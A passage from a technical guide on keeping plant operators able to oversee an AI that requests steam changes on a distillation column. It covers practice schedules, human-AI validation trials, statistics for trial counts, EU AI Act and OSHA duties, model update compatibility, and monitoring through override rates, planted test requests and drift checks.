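### The risk of practising on a live process

A pilot who flies by hand in good weather can usually switch the autopilot back on if something goes wrong. But a distillation column responds so slowly that an operator may make a bad steam setting worse before noticing the mistake. Switching the AI back on might not help, because it may never have run the column in the state the operator has created.

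The plant can estimate whether live practice is worth the risk. If each of the 16 operators controls the steam by hand for half an hour every four weeks, there will be 208 sessions a year. If the column has four real takeovers a year, and practice raises the share that operators handle successfully from 80 to 95 percent, practice prevents 0.6 trips a year (4 × 0.15). It is then worthwhile only if fewer than one session in about 350 causes a trip (208 ÷ 0.6). The lost efficiency matters much less, since the AI would be off for only 104 hours, or 1.2 percent of the year.

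To keep the risk low, the plant can set conditions for every live session:

- The feed is steady, the latest analysis is within the operating domain, and no alarm has sounded for an hour.
- The backup alarm and the trip are working, and nobody is doing maintenance on the column.
- The operator stays within the same 5 percent band as the AI.
- A second qualified operator watches and has no other unit to run.
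- If the bottom temperature moves more than 1 degree from its target, the session ends and the second operator takes over the steam. The AI stays off until the column is steady.

If sessions keep ending early, the plant should move them to the simulator.

### A practice schedule for the column

The starting intervals below are shorter than the four months after which the 1971 experiment found serious losses. They are otherwise guesses, to be corrected using the test results.

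| Practice | Starting interval | Length | Standard for the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the column needs more or less steam before reading the AI's request | Every request | Part of the normal routine | Right in at least 45 of the last 50 cases, judged by the later temperatures |
| Control the steam by hand on the live column, with the AI off | 4 weeks | 30 minutes | The bottom temperature stays within 1 degree of its target |
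| Find false readings and correct disturbances in the simulator | 8 weeks | 1 hour | Names the faulty instrument within three minutes of the alert; starts the right correction within four minutes of the alarm |
| Put the column into its holding state, shut it down and restart it, with the crew in the simulator | 12 weeks, with a ten-minute talk-through halfway | 2 hours | No step missing or out of order; the shift supervisor knows what is happening |

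This takes each operator about 22 hours a year, or slightly less than two 12-hour shifts.

Only the first attempt in each session counts as the test, because operators can't warm up before a real fault. Later attempts are useful for measuring how quickly an operator relearns the skill, but they are weak evidence of how the operator would have coped the day before. The instructor also has to change the fault each time.

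An operator who fails the first attempt practises until they meet the standard, then returns after half the usual interval. After two passes in a row, they go back to the normal schedule. Repeated failures call for longer retraining. In *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019) similarly distinguish training that maintains a skill from training that restores one, depending on how competent the person is at the time.

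The plant should change the interval for everyone only on the results of the whole group, since one person's results are too erratic. An operator with a 70 percent chance of passing would still pass twice in a row about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). For the simulator exercises, the rules might be:

- **Lengthen the interval by half** if at least 15 of the 16 operators pass the first attempt. If each operator really has a 95 percent chance of passing, this will happen in about 81 percent of rounds. If the chance is only 70 percent, it will happen in about 3 percent.
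- **Halve the interval** if four or more fail. At a 70 percent chance of passing, this will happen in about three rounds out of four.
- **Leave it alone** if two or three fail.

An eight-week gap between sessions would therefore become 12 weeks after a good round, then 18. The plant should cap the gap at six months, because little of the evidence supports a longer one for diagnosis or procedures. Anyone who has been away from the console for more than eight weeks takes the simulator test before working alone again. A real takeover can replace a session if the logs show that the operator met the standard without help.

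The plant can also check whether the live sessions are worth keeping. For six months, eight operators could practise on the real column while the other eight spend the same time in the simulator. All 16 would then take the same test on a fault they have not seen. With groups this small, only a large difference would be convincing. But if the simulator group does just as well, the plant has little reason to keep taking the risk of practising on the real column.

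## Testing the operator and the AI together

Suppose the plant's engineers know that 2 percent of the AI's steam requests are wrong, and its instructors know that operators reject 90 percent of bad requests in the simulator. By these figures, operators would approve only two bad requests in every 1,000 requests (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1). But suppose half of the 20 bad requests come from false readings that also mislead the operator, and operators catch only 20 percent of those. They would then approve eight of those ten and one of the other ten, for a total of nine bad requests.

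Testing the operator and the AI separately can't show how much their errors overlap. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) includes the correlation between human and machine errors among the factors that determine how well a team performs, and links it to older research on why groups lose accuracy when their members influence one another. In a 1997 report, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) similarly warned against assuming that a whole control room will work because each part does.

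People also behave differently once they have an AI to rely on. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Improving the AI can therefore make the person and the AI perform worse together.

### What experiments on human-AI pairs have found

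Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

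The result depended on who was better to begin with. Pairs beat both members when the person was the stronger one (g = 0.46), and fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

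Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Testing the AI alone would have given 73 percent accuracy both times.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers from newer research on generative AI, again found that human-AI pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on much less data. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each of three stages.

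Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging for a plant that has divided the work deliberately, but it is a correlation across very different experiments. Many of the first papers came from reviews of fields such as education, software and medicine, so the averages are a poor guide to control rooms.

An AI's usefulness to its human partner depends on how informative its confidence is, as well as how accurate it is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. When the AI's confidence was more informative, people working with it were more likely to score higher than either they or the AI did alone.

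A plant can make the same three comparisons in a simulator by testing the operator without the AI, the AI without an operator, and both together. It should report results for ordinary disturbances and AI failures separately. The AI alone might handle feed changes better than the pair does but trip the column whenever a thermometer sticks, and a single average would hide this.

### A procedure from the nuclear industry

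In *integrated system validation*, working crews run realistic scenarios on a full simulator, using the final displays, procedures and staffing. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) explains how NRC staff judge these tests. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) still refer to the 2012 edition in the NRC's guidance on reviewing interfaces. Most of NUREG-0711 applies directly to a plant with AI, because it concerns whether people and equipment can do the job together.

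In *Validating Cognitive Support for Operators of Complex Human-Machine Systems*, O'Hara and Wachtel start by assuming that performance is unacceptable and require the test to show otherwise. The opposite assumption would favour small, careless tests, since they rarely produce convincing evidence of a problem.

#### Crews and scenarios

Test crews should resemble the people who will do the job, including the less experienced ones, and some tests should use the smallest crew the plant allows. The NRC excludes anyone from the design organisation, anyone who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews picked for their good performance. O'Hara and Wachtel also warn against using only volunteers. Those running the test may work for the same company as the designers but must have had no part in the design.

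Crews get the same training as other operators and practise until their performance stops improving. They must not practise the test scenarios.

Scenarios should cover normal operation, equipment faults, failures of automation and displays, and problems that the procedures don't fully address. The NRC also asks for sudden rises in workload after a quiet period, and for situations designed to provoke human error, to test whether crews can recover. It warns against filling the test with textbook accidents or events that everyone expects to go well.

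The test for the column needs to include each kind of AI failure on the training list, with causes not used in training. It also needs a handover during an alarm flood and long stretches in which the AI works correctly.

#### Pass criteria

The team sets the criteria before the first trial so that it is not tempted afterwards to count a late correction as early enough. According to the NRC, a criterion can be based on an engineering requirement, a comparison with an accepted system, a norm from many earlier systems, or expert judgement. The NRC also separates measures used to decide whether the design passes from diagnostic measures, which help to explain the result.

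| Measure for the column | Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trips the operator had time to prevent | None in the planned trials | Requirement |
| Start of the right correction | Within four minutes of the alarm | Requirement, from the time before the trip |
| Bad requests approved | At most 10 percent | Expert judgement |
| Good requests rejected | At most 2 percent | Expert judgement, from the cost of wasted steam |
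| Time left when the column recovers | No shorter on average than without the AI | Comparison with the old way of working |
| Situation awareness and workload | No pass mark | Diagnostic |

If the pair fails a criterion, the plant has to correct the cause and test again before it accepts the design. Whether the pair passes or fails, someone who did not do the calculations should check them. The NRC's 1997 report notes that people tend to recheck unfavourable results more carefully than favourable ones.

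#### Comparison with the old way of working

To find out whether the AI has made the job safer, the plant should also have the same crews run the column with conventional controllers and no AI, because an absolute standard doesn't measure the difference. Half the crews should start with the AI and half without it, and each crew should face a different version of the disturbance the second time.

The plant should make this comparison before the AI goes into service. Two years later the operators may be out of practice at working without it, which would make the AI look better than it is.

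#### Running the trials

When only a few crews are tested, assigning scenarios at random can distort the result. If a weak crew gets the easy scenarios and a strong crew gets the hard ones, both may pass, although the weak crew would have failed the hard ones. The NRC therefore recommends giving each crew a similar mix of scenarios. The order of the scenarios can also affect the result, so three crews can run scenarios A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each scenario comes first once.

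Test staff who play a maintenance technician on the phone need a script. Ideally, neither they nor the crew know which fault is coming, because staff who know can give it away by hesitating. A small pilot test with other operators will show whether the script and recording equipment work.

This kind of test comes late, when changes are expensive. Idaho National Laboratory therefore describes how to spread validation throughout the design process. A plant could test the request screen with four operators months before the full simulator is ready.

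### What to measure

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Missed and late interventions | Whether operators correct the AI in time | Serious events are rare, so each trial supplies little data |
| Wrongly followed advice | Whether operators approve bad requests | Some operators would have made the same mistake without advice |
| Questions during a frozen simulation | What operators know about the process at that moment | The questions can change what operators look at next |
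| Workload ratings | How demanding the work felt | Ratings can miss a short overload |
| Eye tracking | Where operators looked, and when | Looking at a reading doesn't mean taking it in |
| System logs | Every action and its exact time | Logs don't record why an operator did nothing |

The first two measures matter most because they directly record how well the job is done. To identify late interventions, engineers have to find, for each scenario, the last moment when intervening would help, which they can do by running the scenario with no operator. That run also shows whether the column would have recovered by itself, in which case a successful trial proves little. Runs without the AI provide a baseline for the second measure. If operators wrongly cut the steam in 5 percent of the baseline runs and in 20 percent of the runs with bad advice, the advice probably accounts for most of the difference.

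#### Freezing the simulation

The *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique* (SAGAT) tests what operators know. The simulator stops at a moment they can't predict, the screens go blank, and they answer questions about the process. The column's operator might have to say whether the bottom temperature is falling, whether the column needs more heat, and what the temperature will be in five minutes. The team then compares the answers with the simulator's records.

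*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 systematic reviews covering 38 measurement tools. SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity, and the paper suggests it as current best practice despite concerns about its practicality. Operators have to answer from memory while the simulation is frozen, and a question about the steam valve may prompt them to watch the valve after the restart. The plant should therefore measure how quickly operators intervene in separate runs without freezes. When it compares two displays, it should ask every operator the same questions at the same points, unlike in the Torino experiments.

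High scores for situation awareness don't guarantee good performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between the two. An operator can know that a column is cooling and still choose the wrong correction.

#### Workload

With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), operators rate six aspects of a task after finishing it: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the work. But according to the NRC's 1997 report, people may remember the beginning and end of a scenario better than the middle, and measurements over long intervals can miss momentary overload.

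A low workload rating may mean that the AI made the job easier or that the operator stopped checking it, so the team has to read workload ratings together with the number of bad requests the operator approved.

#### Eye and log data

Moens and colleagues classify eye tracking as a measure mainly of perception, the first part of situation awareness. It can show that an operator never looked at the bottom temperature, which is useful when something goes wrong. But looking at a reading doesn't prove that the operator understood it. The Berlin students opened every relevant reading and still followed a false diagnosis. Heart rate is even harder to interpret because it also rises with emotion and physical effort.

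Logs are the easiest data to collect, and the plant can keep collecting them during normal operation. If an operator approves a request two seconds after it appears, they probably didn't have time to check it properly. When an operator does nothing for three minutes, the instructor can't tell from the log whether they decided to wait, and has to ask them, preferably during a replay.

### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

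The plant needs to know what operators do. A trust questionnaire is much easier to run than 60 simulator trials, but it measures only an attitude. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so more trusting people did not necessarily depend on the automation more. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (USAARL) similarly concluded that aviators' reported trust was not enough to predict how they used automation in a simulated task.

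Operators' trust ratings can differ from how they use the AI. An operator who distrusts the AI may still approve its requests because three alarms are sounding. Another may trust it completely but check every request because the procedure requires it. On a trust questionnaire, the second operator looks like the greater risk. Trust ratings can help explain why operators ignore a useful tool, but they shouldn't count towards passing the test.

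### How many trials are enough

If an operator and an AI complete 20 trials together without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 14 percent is still plausible at 95 percent confidence. If they fail in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 5 percent when p is 14 percent.

To show that the failure rate is below 5 percent, the plant needs 59 trials without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing that it is below 1 percent takes 299. If the plan allows one failure, the 5 percent target requires 93 trials. The team has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials after a failure until the result looks acceptable invalidates the calculation.

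#### Repeated trials from the same crew

Few plants have 59 crews, so each crew usually runs several trials. Those trials are not independent, because a crew that misreads one situation is more likely than others to misread the next. The *within-crew correlation* measures how alike a crew's results are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different crews, and 1 if each crew's trials all end the same way.

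If 12 crews run five trials each and the correlation is 0.2, the usual approximation is:

60 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2) = 60 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 33

The 60 trials are worth about 33 independent ones, and even if all 60 are clean, a failure rate near 9 percent remains plausible.

| Within-crew correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate still plausible after 60 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5% |
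| 0.2 | 33 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Adding crews helps much more than adding trials per crew. At a correlation of 0.2, 28 crews would each need three trials without a failure to meet the 5 percent target, while 12 crews would each need 236. The team can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so it has to use other data, such as response times, or assume a cautious value.

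The correction matters when the crews tested are a sample from a larger group. If the column's plant tests all 16 of its operators equally, it can omit the correction when judging its present staff, but it still needs the correction when predicting how future operators will do.

#### What the numbers mean for the plant

If the column has four real takeovers a year, a 9 percent failure rate would mean about one failure every three years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious a failure would be. The figure applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. Sixty trials without a failure when a thermometer is stuck provide almost no evidence about performance with an unfamiliar feed.

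Comparisons with the old way of working need even more data. If crews trip the column in 10 percent of trials without the AI and 5 percent with it, the plant would need about 430 independent trials under each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The column's criterion therefore compares the time left at recovery, which gives some information in every trial.

The NRC accepts that full statistical proof is often impractical, because a validation covers many conditions with few crews in each. It asks for a margin of error and for agreement between related measures. Twelve crews that all recover with at least three minutes to spare are more reassuring than twelve that all recover with only seconds left.

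### An example of a weak validation

Suppose the supplier of the column's AI reports that operators "handled 20 out of 20 AI failures" and rated their trust in the system at 8.6 out of 10. Four senior operators volunteered for the test, and each ran five trials in a 30-minute session after hearing that the AI would make mistakes. They used version 3.1 of the model, but the plant is about to install version 3.2.

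Even if the test were otherwise sound, 20 trials from four people provide only about as much information as 11 independent trials, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between trials by the same person. A failure rate as high as 24 percent would still be plausible.

Announcing the failures was the more serious flaw in the test, because the operators never had to notice one unprompted. The supplier could have mixed unannounced failures with periods of normal operation. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX were similarly unrealistic because they left out the alerts that would accompany a failure.

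The volunteers were probably more confident and more interested in the AI than their colleagues. Their results may show what operators with years of experience can do, but the operator on duty when the feed changes may have only six months' experience.

Half an hour is too short for operators to get bored or fall into the habit of approving requests without checking. But 59 four-hour sessions with a single failure in each would take 236 hours of simulator time. A reasonable compromise is to run most trials in sessions of about an hour and add a dozen long ones, with the failure late in the session. The team should report the long sessions separately, because if operators miss more failures in them, the short trials have overestimated how well the operator and the AI will do at work.

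The earlier result may not apply to version 3.2 at all, since retraining may have removed some of the errors the operators caught and added others. At a minimum, the supplier should run both versions on the same plant records and list every request that differs. If version 3.2 makes a new kind of error or requests changes at different times, operators must work with it in new trials before the plant can use the earlier result.

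## Meeting legal duties and retraining when the AI changes

When the supplier replaces version 3.1 of the column's AI with version 3.2, the plant has to work out how much of its operators' training is still valid. The law sets a minimum for this, but for many process plants the most important rules are older ones on hazardous processes. The European Union's AI Act adds less than readers might expect.

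### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its heaviest duties apply only to AI that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act, the *provider* is the company that supplies a system and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk duties.

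| Article | Who must act | Duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI | Take measures to support the AI literacy of staff | Since February 2025; softened in July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
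| 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months | Same dates as Article 14 |

Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. A system can comply with these requirements and still have operators who don't check it. A provider might try to meet the automation bias requirement with a warning in the manual, but most of the Berlin students who had received such a warning still missed the aid's first failure.

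*Article 26*, on the European Commission's site, does not define "necessary" competence. A plant could use observable standards, like those for the column's operator, to show an inspector how it interpreted the word. If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing high-risk AI.

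Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, calls only for measures to support literacy, without requiring anyone to guarantee a particular level. Halldale has published advice to flight schools that still describes the old duty. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that organisations need no certificate or standard course. It recommends keeping records and offering refresher training when AI systems change, and warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

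Organisations preparing for the later dates have few official standards to work from. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the requested standards for high-risk AI had been published by then, and it covers providers' quality management. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new deadlines apply whether or not the other standards are ready.

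### Which process plants the Act covers

A plant's AI can be high-risk because of what the plant supplies. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, 2026) lists three conditions for infrastructure: the AI must be a safety component, it must help run a listed service such as the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and the authorities must have designated its user as a critical entity. A factory that makes butadiene does not supply any of these.

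It can be unclear which AI tools count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples that classify an AI as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. One control-room tool could fit both descriptions, so its owner should ask the regulator which applies and keep a record of the answer.

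AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product that an outside body must assess. These products include pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both common in process plants. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of an AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. An AI meant only to save energy can also qualify if its failure would endanger people or property, but purely financial loss does not count.

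On this reading, the column's AI is probably not high-risk. It optimises steam use, and a separate trip shuts the column down safely if the AI fails, so the likely result of an error is lost production. That would change if the AI could disable the trip or push the column into a dangerous state before the trip acted. The guidelines are a draft, and a real plant would need legal advice on its own equipment. If the plant is in the EU, Article 4 applies whether or not the AI is high-risk.

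The Omnibus moved machinery to a separate system. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules, to take effect by 2 August 2028.

### How the Act reaches aviation

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly to high-risk AI in aircraft. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk design requirements "into account" when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. *Article 108* introduced this duty, and the Omnibus extended it to seven more articles of the EU's aviation law. The design requirements include Article 14 but not Article 26, which is in a different part of the Act. Airlines' duties to train people to oversee such AI therefore have to come from aviation law.

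On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It would bar a model from learning while in operation and require its developers to control each update, but as a proposal it does not bind airlines. It is a general framework, and Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply it to each area of aviation.

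The concept paper is guidance, and its third issue is still a draft. EASA accepted comments on the draft until 12 August 2026 and still listed it as "Proposed Issue 3" in early December.

EASA's paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities shows that an airline should prepare to explain how it will train people, alert them, let them override the AI and help them recover. It should also prepare to explain how it will detect declining performance, drift and unexpected behaviour after the AI enters service. If the airline waits for the final rules before collecting any of this evidence, it will have no baseline for later comparison.

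### The United States and process-safety law

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a nonbinding plan. It distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in use. The roadmap treats learned AI as the easier case because engineers can test a fixed version before its release. A law that Congress passed in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that changes an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. Manufacturers would therefore have to disclose an AI that did this.

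The NRC has a strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 to prepare its staff to review AI, and in 2024 it published principles for nuclear AI with its Canadian and British counterparts. Neither document binds plants, but the NRC's long-standing regulations do. They allow only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, to work a reactor's controls, and they require operators to requalify at least every two years. A 2025 executive order directed the commission to revise its regulations wholesale, so plants should check the current text.

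The most useful rule for the column is the process safety management standard from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It covers plants that hold more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds of many flammable liquids. Although the standard does not mention AI, it requires plants to have a written procedure for managing changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures, and to train affected operators in a change before start-up. Operators also need refresher training at least every three years.

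OSHA exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, such as a new valve of the same type. A retrained model does not easily fit this exemption, because no specification fully describes what the old model did. The safest approach is to treat every retrained model as a change.

European plants with large quantities of dangerous substances have similar duties under the Seveso III directive, which requires a safety management system that covers training and modifications. Britain's HSE expects employers to assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety, under the same general duties that apply to other equipment.

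### Why an update can undo training

Retraining can make an AI more accurate but its operators worse at catching its errors. Suppose version 3.1 makes 20 wrong requests in every 1,000, all for too little steam. Operators know this pattern and catch 90 percent of them, so two get through. Version 3.2 makes 15 wrong requests in every 1,000, but five are for too much steam, and operators catch 20 percent of those. They still catch 90 percent of the other ten, so five errors now get through, four of them the new kind.

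Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). People in their experiments learned when a simulated adviser tended to be wrong. An update that made the adviser more accurate could still make the person and adviser perform worse together if it introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the adviser. The task was simple and the participants weren't control-room operators, but the mechanism should be the same wherever people learn when to trust an AI.

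They also proposed a measure of how compatible an update is with what people already know:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose version 3.1 is right in 392 of 400 test cases and version 3.2 in 394. If both are right in 388, compatibility is 388 ÷ 392, or 99 percent. Version 3.2 is right in two more cases overall, but it also gets four cases wrong that version 3.1 got right. Operators have to learn about these new errors, which can't be seen from the accuracy figures alone.

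### A procedure for each update

#### Compare the versions

The plant needs a fixed set of scenarios to run on both versions. For the column, the 400 scenarios might include the 100 runs at and beyond the edge of the operating domain, 60 past near misses and training failures, and 240 ordinary situations from every season. Engineers can compare single requests using recorded data, but they need to run the process model when the AI's first action affects what happens next.

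The plant should not give the scenarios to whoever trains the model, because the new version might learn to handle those cases and little else. The plant can add new near misses to the set but should keep the original cases so that results remain comparable across updates.

The engineers list each request that has appeared, disappeared, or changed in direction, size or timing. They also compare the confidence warnings and the reasons shown on the screen. If an explanation used to mention feed temperature and now mentions pressure, the operator may check the wrong reading, even when the request is the same.

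#### Classify the change

An experienced operator and an engineer who did not retrain the model classify the update together, based on its most serious difference from the previous version. If they disagree, the more demanding response applies.

| What changed | Example | Response before the new version enters service |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing an operator would notice | Requests differ by less than 0.2 percentage points and ten seconds | A notice with the new version number |
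| A familiar behaviour shifts or becomes more common | The AI asks for the same steam cuts a minute earlier | A 15-minute briefing with replayed examples and a few questions |
| A new kind of error appears, an ability disappears, or operators have less time | The AI asks for too much steam after a cold feed | Simulator retraining with an unannounced example, to the original standard |
| The AI gains authority | Its steam band widens from 5 to 8 percent | New task allocation and validation trials, then simulator retraining |

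Operators may also need a briefing when an old error in the AI is fixed, because those who still expect its steam requests to be too low may reject good ones.

#### Release it cautiously

Even if all 400 scenarios show no difference and represent the plant's normal work well, the two versions could still differ in up to about 0.75 percent of cases, at 95 percent confidence. At 12 requests a day, that is about 33 requests a year.

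The plant can therefore run the new version alongside the old one for four weeks without letting it control anything, which adds about 336 requests to compare. Once the new version takes control, it should need approval for every change for the first two weeks. The old version stays ready in case the engineers have to restore it. If they do, operators need to be told about that switch too.

Nobody should supervise the new version before completing the required training. If the update needs a one-hour simulator session, all 16 operators have to finish it before the changeover, or before returning to the console if they are on leave. Weekly updates would make this impossible. A limit of one planned update a quarter, with exceptions for urgent safety fixes, would give operators time to learn how each version behaves.

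#### Check who is legally responsible

A plant that retrains the model in a high-risk AI system itself may take on the supplier's duties. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Buyers should therefore ask the supplier to include planned retraining in the original assessment. If the deployer does become the provider, the original supplier generally has to tell it about known limitations and failure modes, which trainers also need to know.

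Updates can also end an AI system's exemption from the high-risk rules. McCann FitzGerald notes that infrastructure AI in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. A water company that installs a model before the December 2027 cutoff and retrains it in 2029 has to decide whether the retraining is a significant design change.

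### Monitoring the AI in service

#### What a falling override rate means

The *override rate* is the share of the AI's requests that operators reject. Managers may welcome a fall, because it looks as if the AI has improved. It can equally mean that operators have stopped checking. In this example, the rate halves for two different reasons:

| Per 1,000 requests | Before | The AI improves | Operators check less |
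|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong requests | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Share of wrong requests rejected | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Share of good requests rejected | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Override rate | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Wrong requests approved | 2 | 0.5 | 11 |

The last row shows the difference, but the plant cannot see it directly, since nobody noticed those errors at the time.

#### Planted test cases

Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, who rarely see a real weapon. Software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then reveals the test. A plant can test its operators the same way by occasionally replacing a request from the AI with a deliberately wrong one.

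The test must not affect the process. Conventional software blocks the planted request even if the operator approves it, then immediately identifies it as a test. The software starts a test only when the column is steady and no alarm is active, and cancels it if either condition changes. It must never falsify a live reading, so the request has to be wrong given the column's true state. For example, the request could be for a 3 percent steam cut when the bottom of the column is already slightly below its expected temperature.

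If the plant inserts 20 test cases among 1,000 requests, operators who still catch 90 percent should reject about 18 of them, while those who catch 45 percent should reject about nine. A threshold of 15 rejections separates the two groups well. Operators at 90 percent would fall below it about 1 percent of the time, and those at 45 percent would reach it less than 1 percent of the time.

These numbers describe only the group as a whole, because twenty cases across 16 operators is little more than one each, far too few to judge any individual. Planted requests also don't test whether operators would notice the AI failing to act, so that still needs testing in the simulator.

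The tests may improve checking as well as measure it. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 30 percent of targets when targets appeared in 1 percent of images, but only 7 percent when they appeared in half. Going from 2 to 4 percent is a much smaller increase, so the benefit may be slight. The main drawback is that an operator may dismiss a strange request as a test during a real upset. Operators should know that the software never plants requests during an upset, and that the right response is the same whether or not a request is a test.

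#### Late interventions and near misses

For each real disturbance, the plant can record how many minutes were left when the operator started the right correction. With about four takeovers a year, a single figure means little, but a correction started with less than a minute left deserves the same investigation as a trip.

Logs miss cases where luck or a colleague prevented trouble. Operators have to report those, and a fall in reports is as ambiguous as a fall in overrides. There may be fewer near misses, or people may have stopped writing them down. Comparing the reports with the logs helps distinguish the two. If the logs contain eight late corrections and operators reported only one, the reporting system needs attention first.

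#### Drift

Override rates are a poor measure of drift because they depend on what operators notice. The engineers can check for drift independently by having software record how often the bottom temperature ends up more than 1 degree from the AI's prediction after an approved request.

Suppose this normally happens roughly four times a week, or in 5 percent of about 84 approved requests. Eight or more in a week would happen by chance about once every four months, so the engineers might investigate after two such weeks in a row. A single large or dangerous error needs immediate investigation. The engineers also check whether the feed is moving towards the edge of the operating domain, since this can give a warning before the predictions get worse.

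The plant should decide in advance how to respond to errors. For example, if the engineers cannot explain them within a day, the AI could go back to giving advice only. A dirty heat exchanger or a failing sensor can produce the same pattern of errors as an outdated model, so retraining should wait until the engineers know the cause.

### Staffing, reporting and the off switch

#### Staffing and fatigue

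A plant that cuts its crew because the AI does part of the work may no longer be able to run without it. The operator can still switch the AI off, but cannot control the column by hand while watching three other units. Before reducing the crew, managers should test the smaller crew in the simulator, at night-shift staffing, with the AI off and a disturbance on another unit. If the crew can't cope, the plant needs more people or a holding state that operators can start quickly.

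Training also requires shift cover. The column's practice schedule takes 22 hours a year for each of 16 operators, or about 29 twelve-hour shifts in total. If the budget doesn't include those shifts, the practice sessions will be the first thing cancelled when someone is ill.

Fatigue makes careful checking harder. Before the 2005 explosion at the Texas City refinery, some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row, and the US Chemical Safety Board later called for an industry standard on fatigue. The obvious protection is to limit consecutive shifts and overtime. A plant can also compare how many test errors, inserted on purpose, crews catch early and late in a shift, which will take about a year of data. If they catch fewer late in the shift, the plant should change the work or the roster.

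#### Protected reporting

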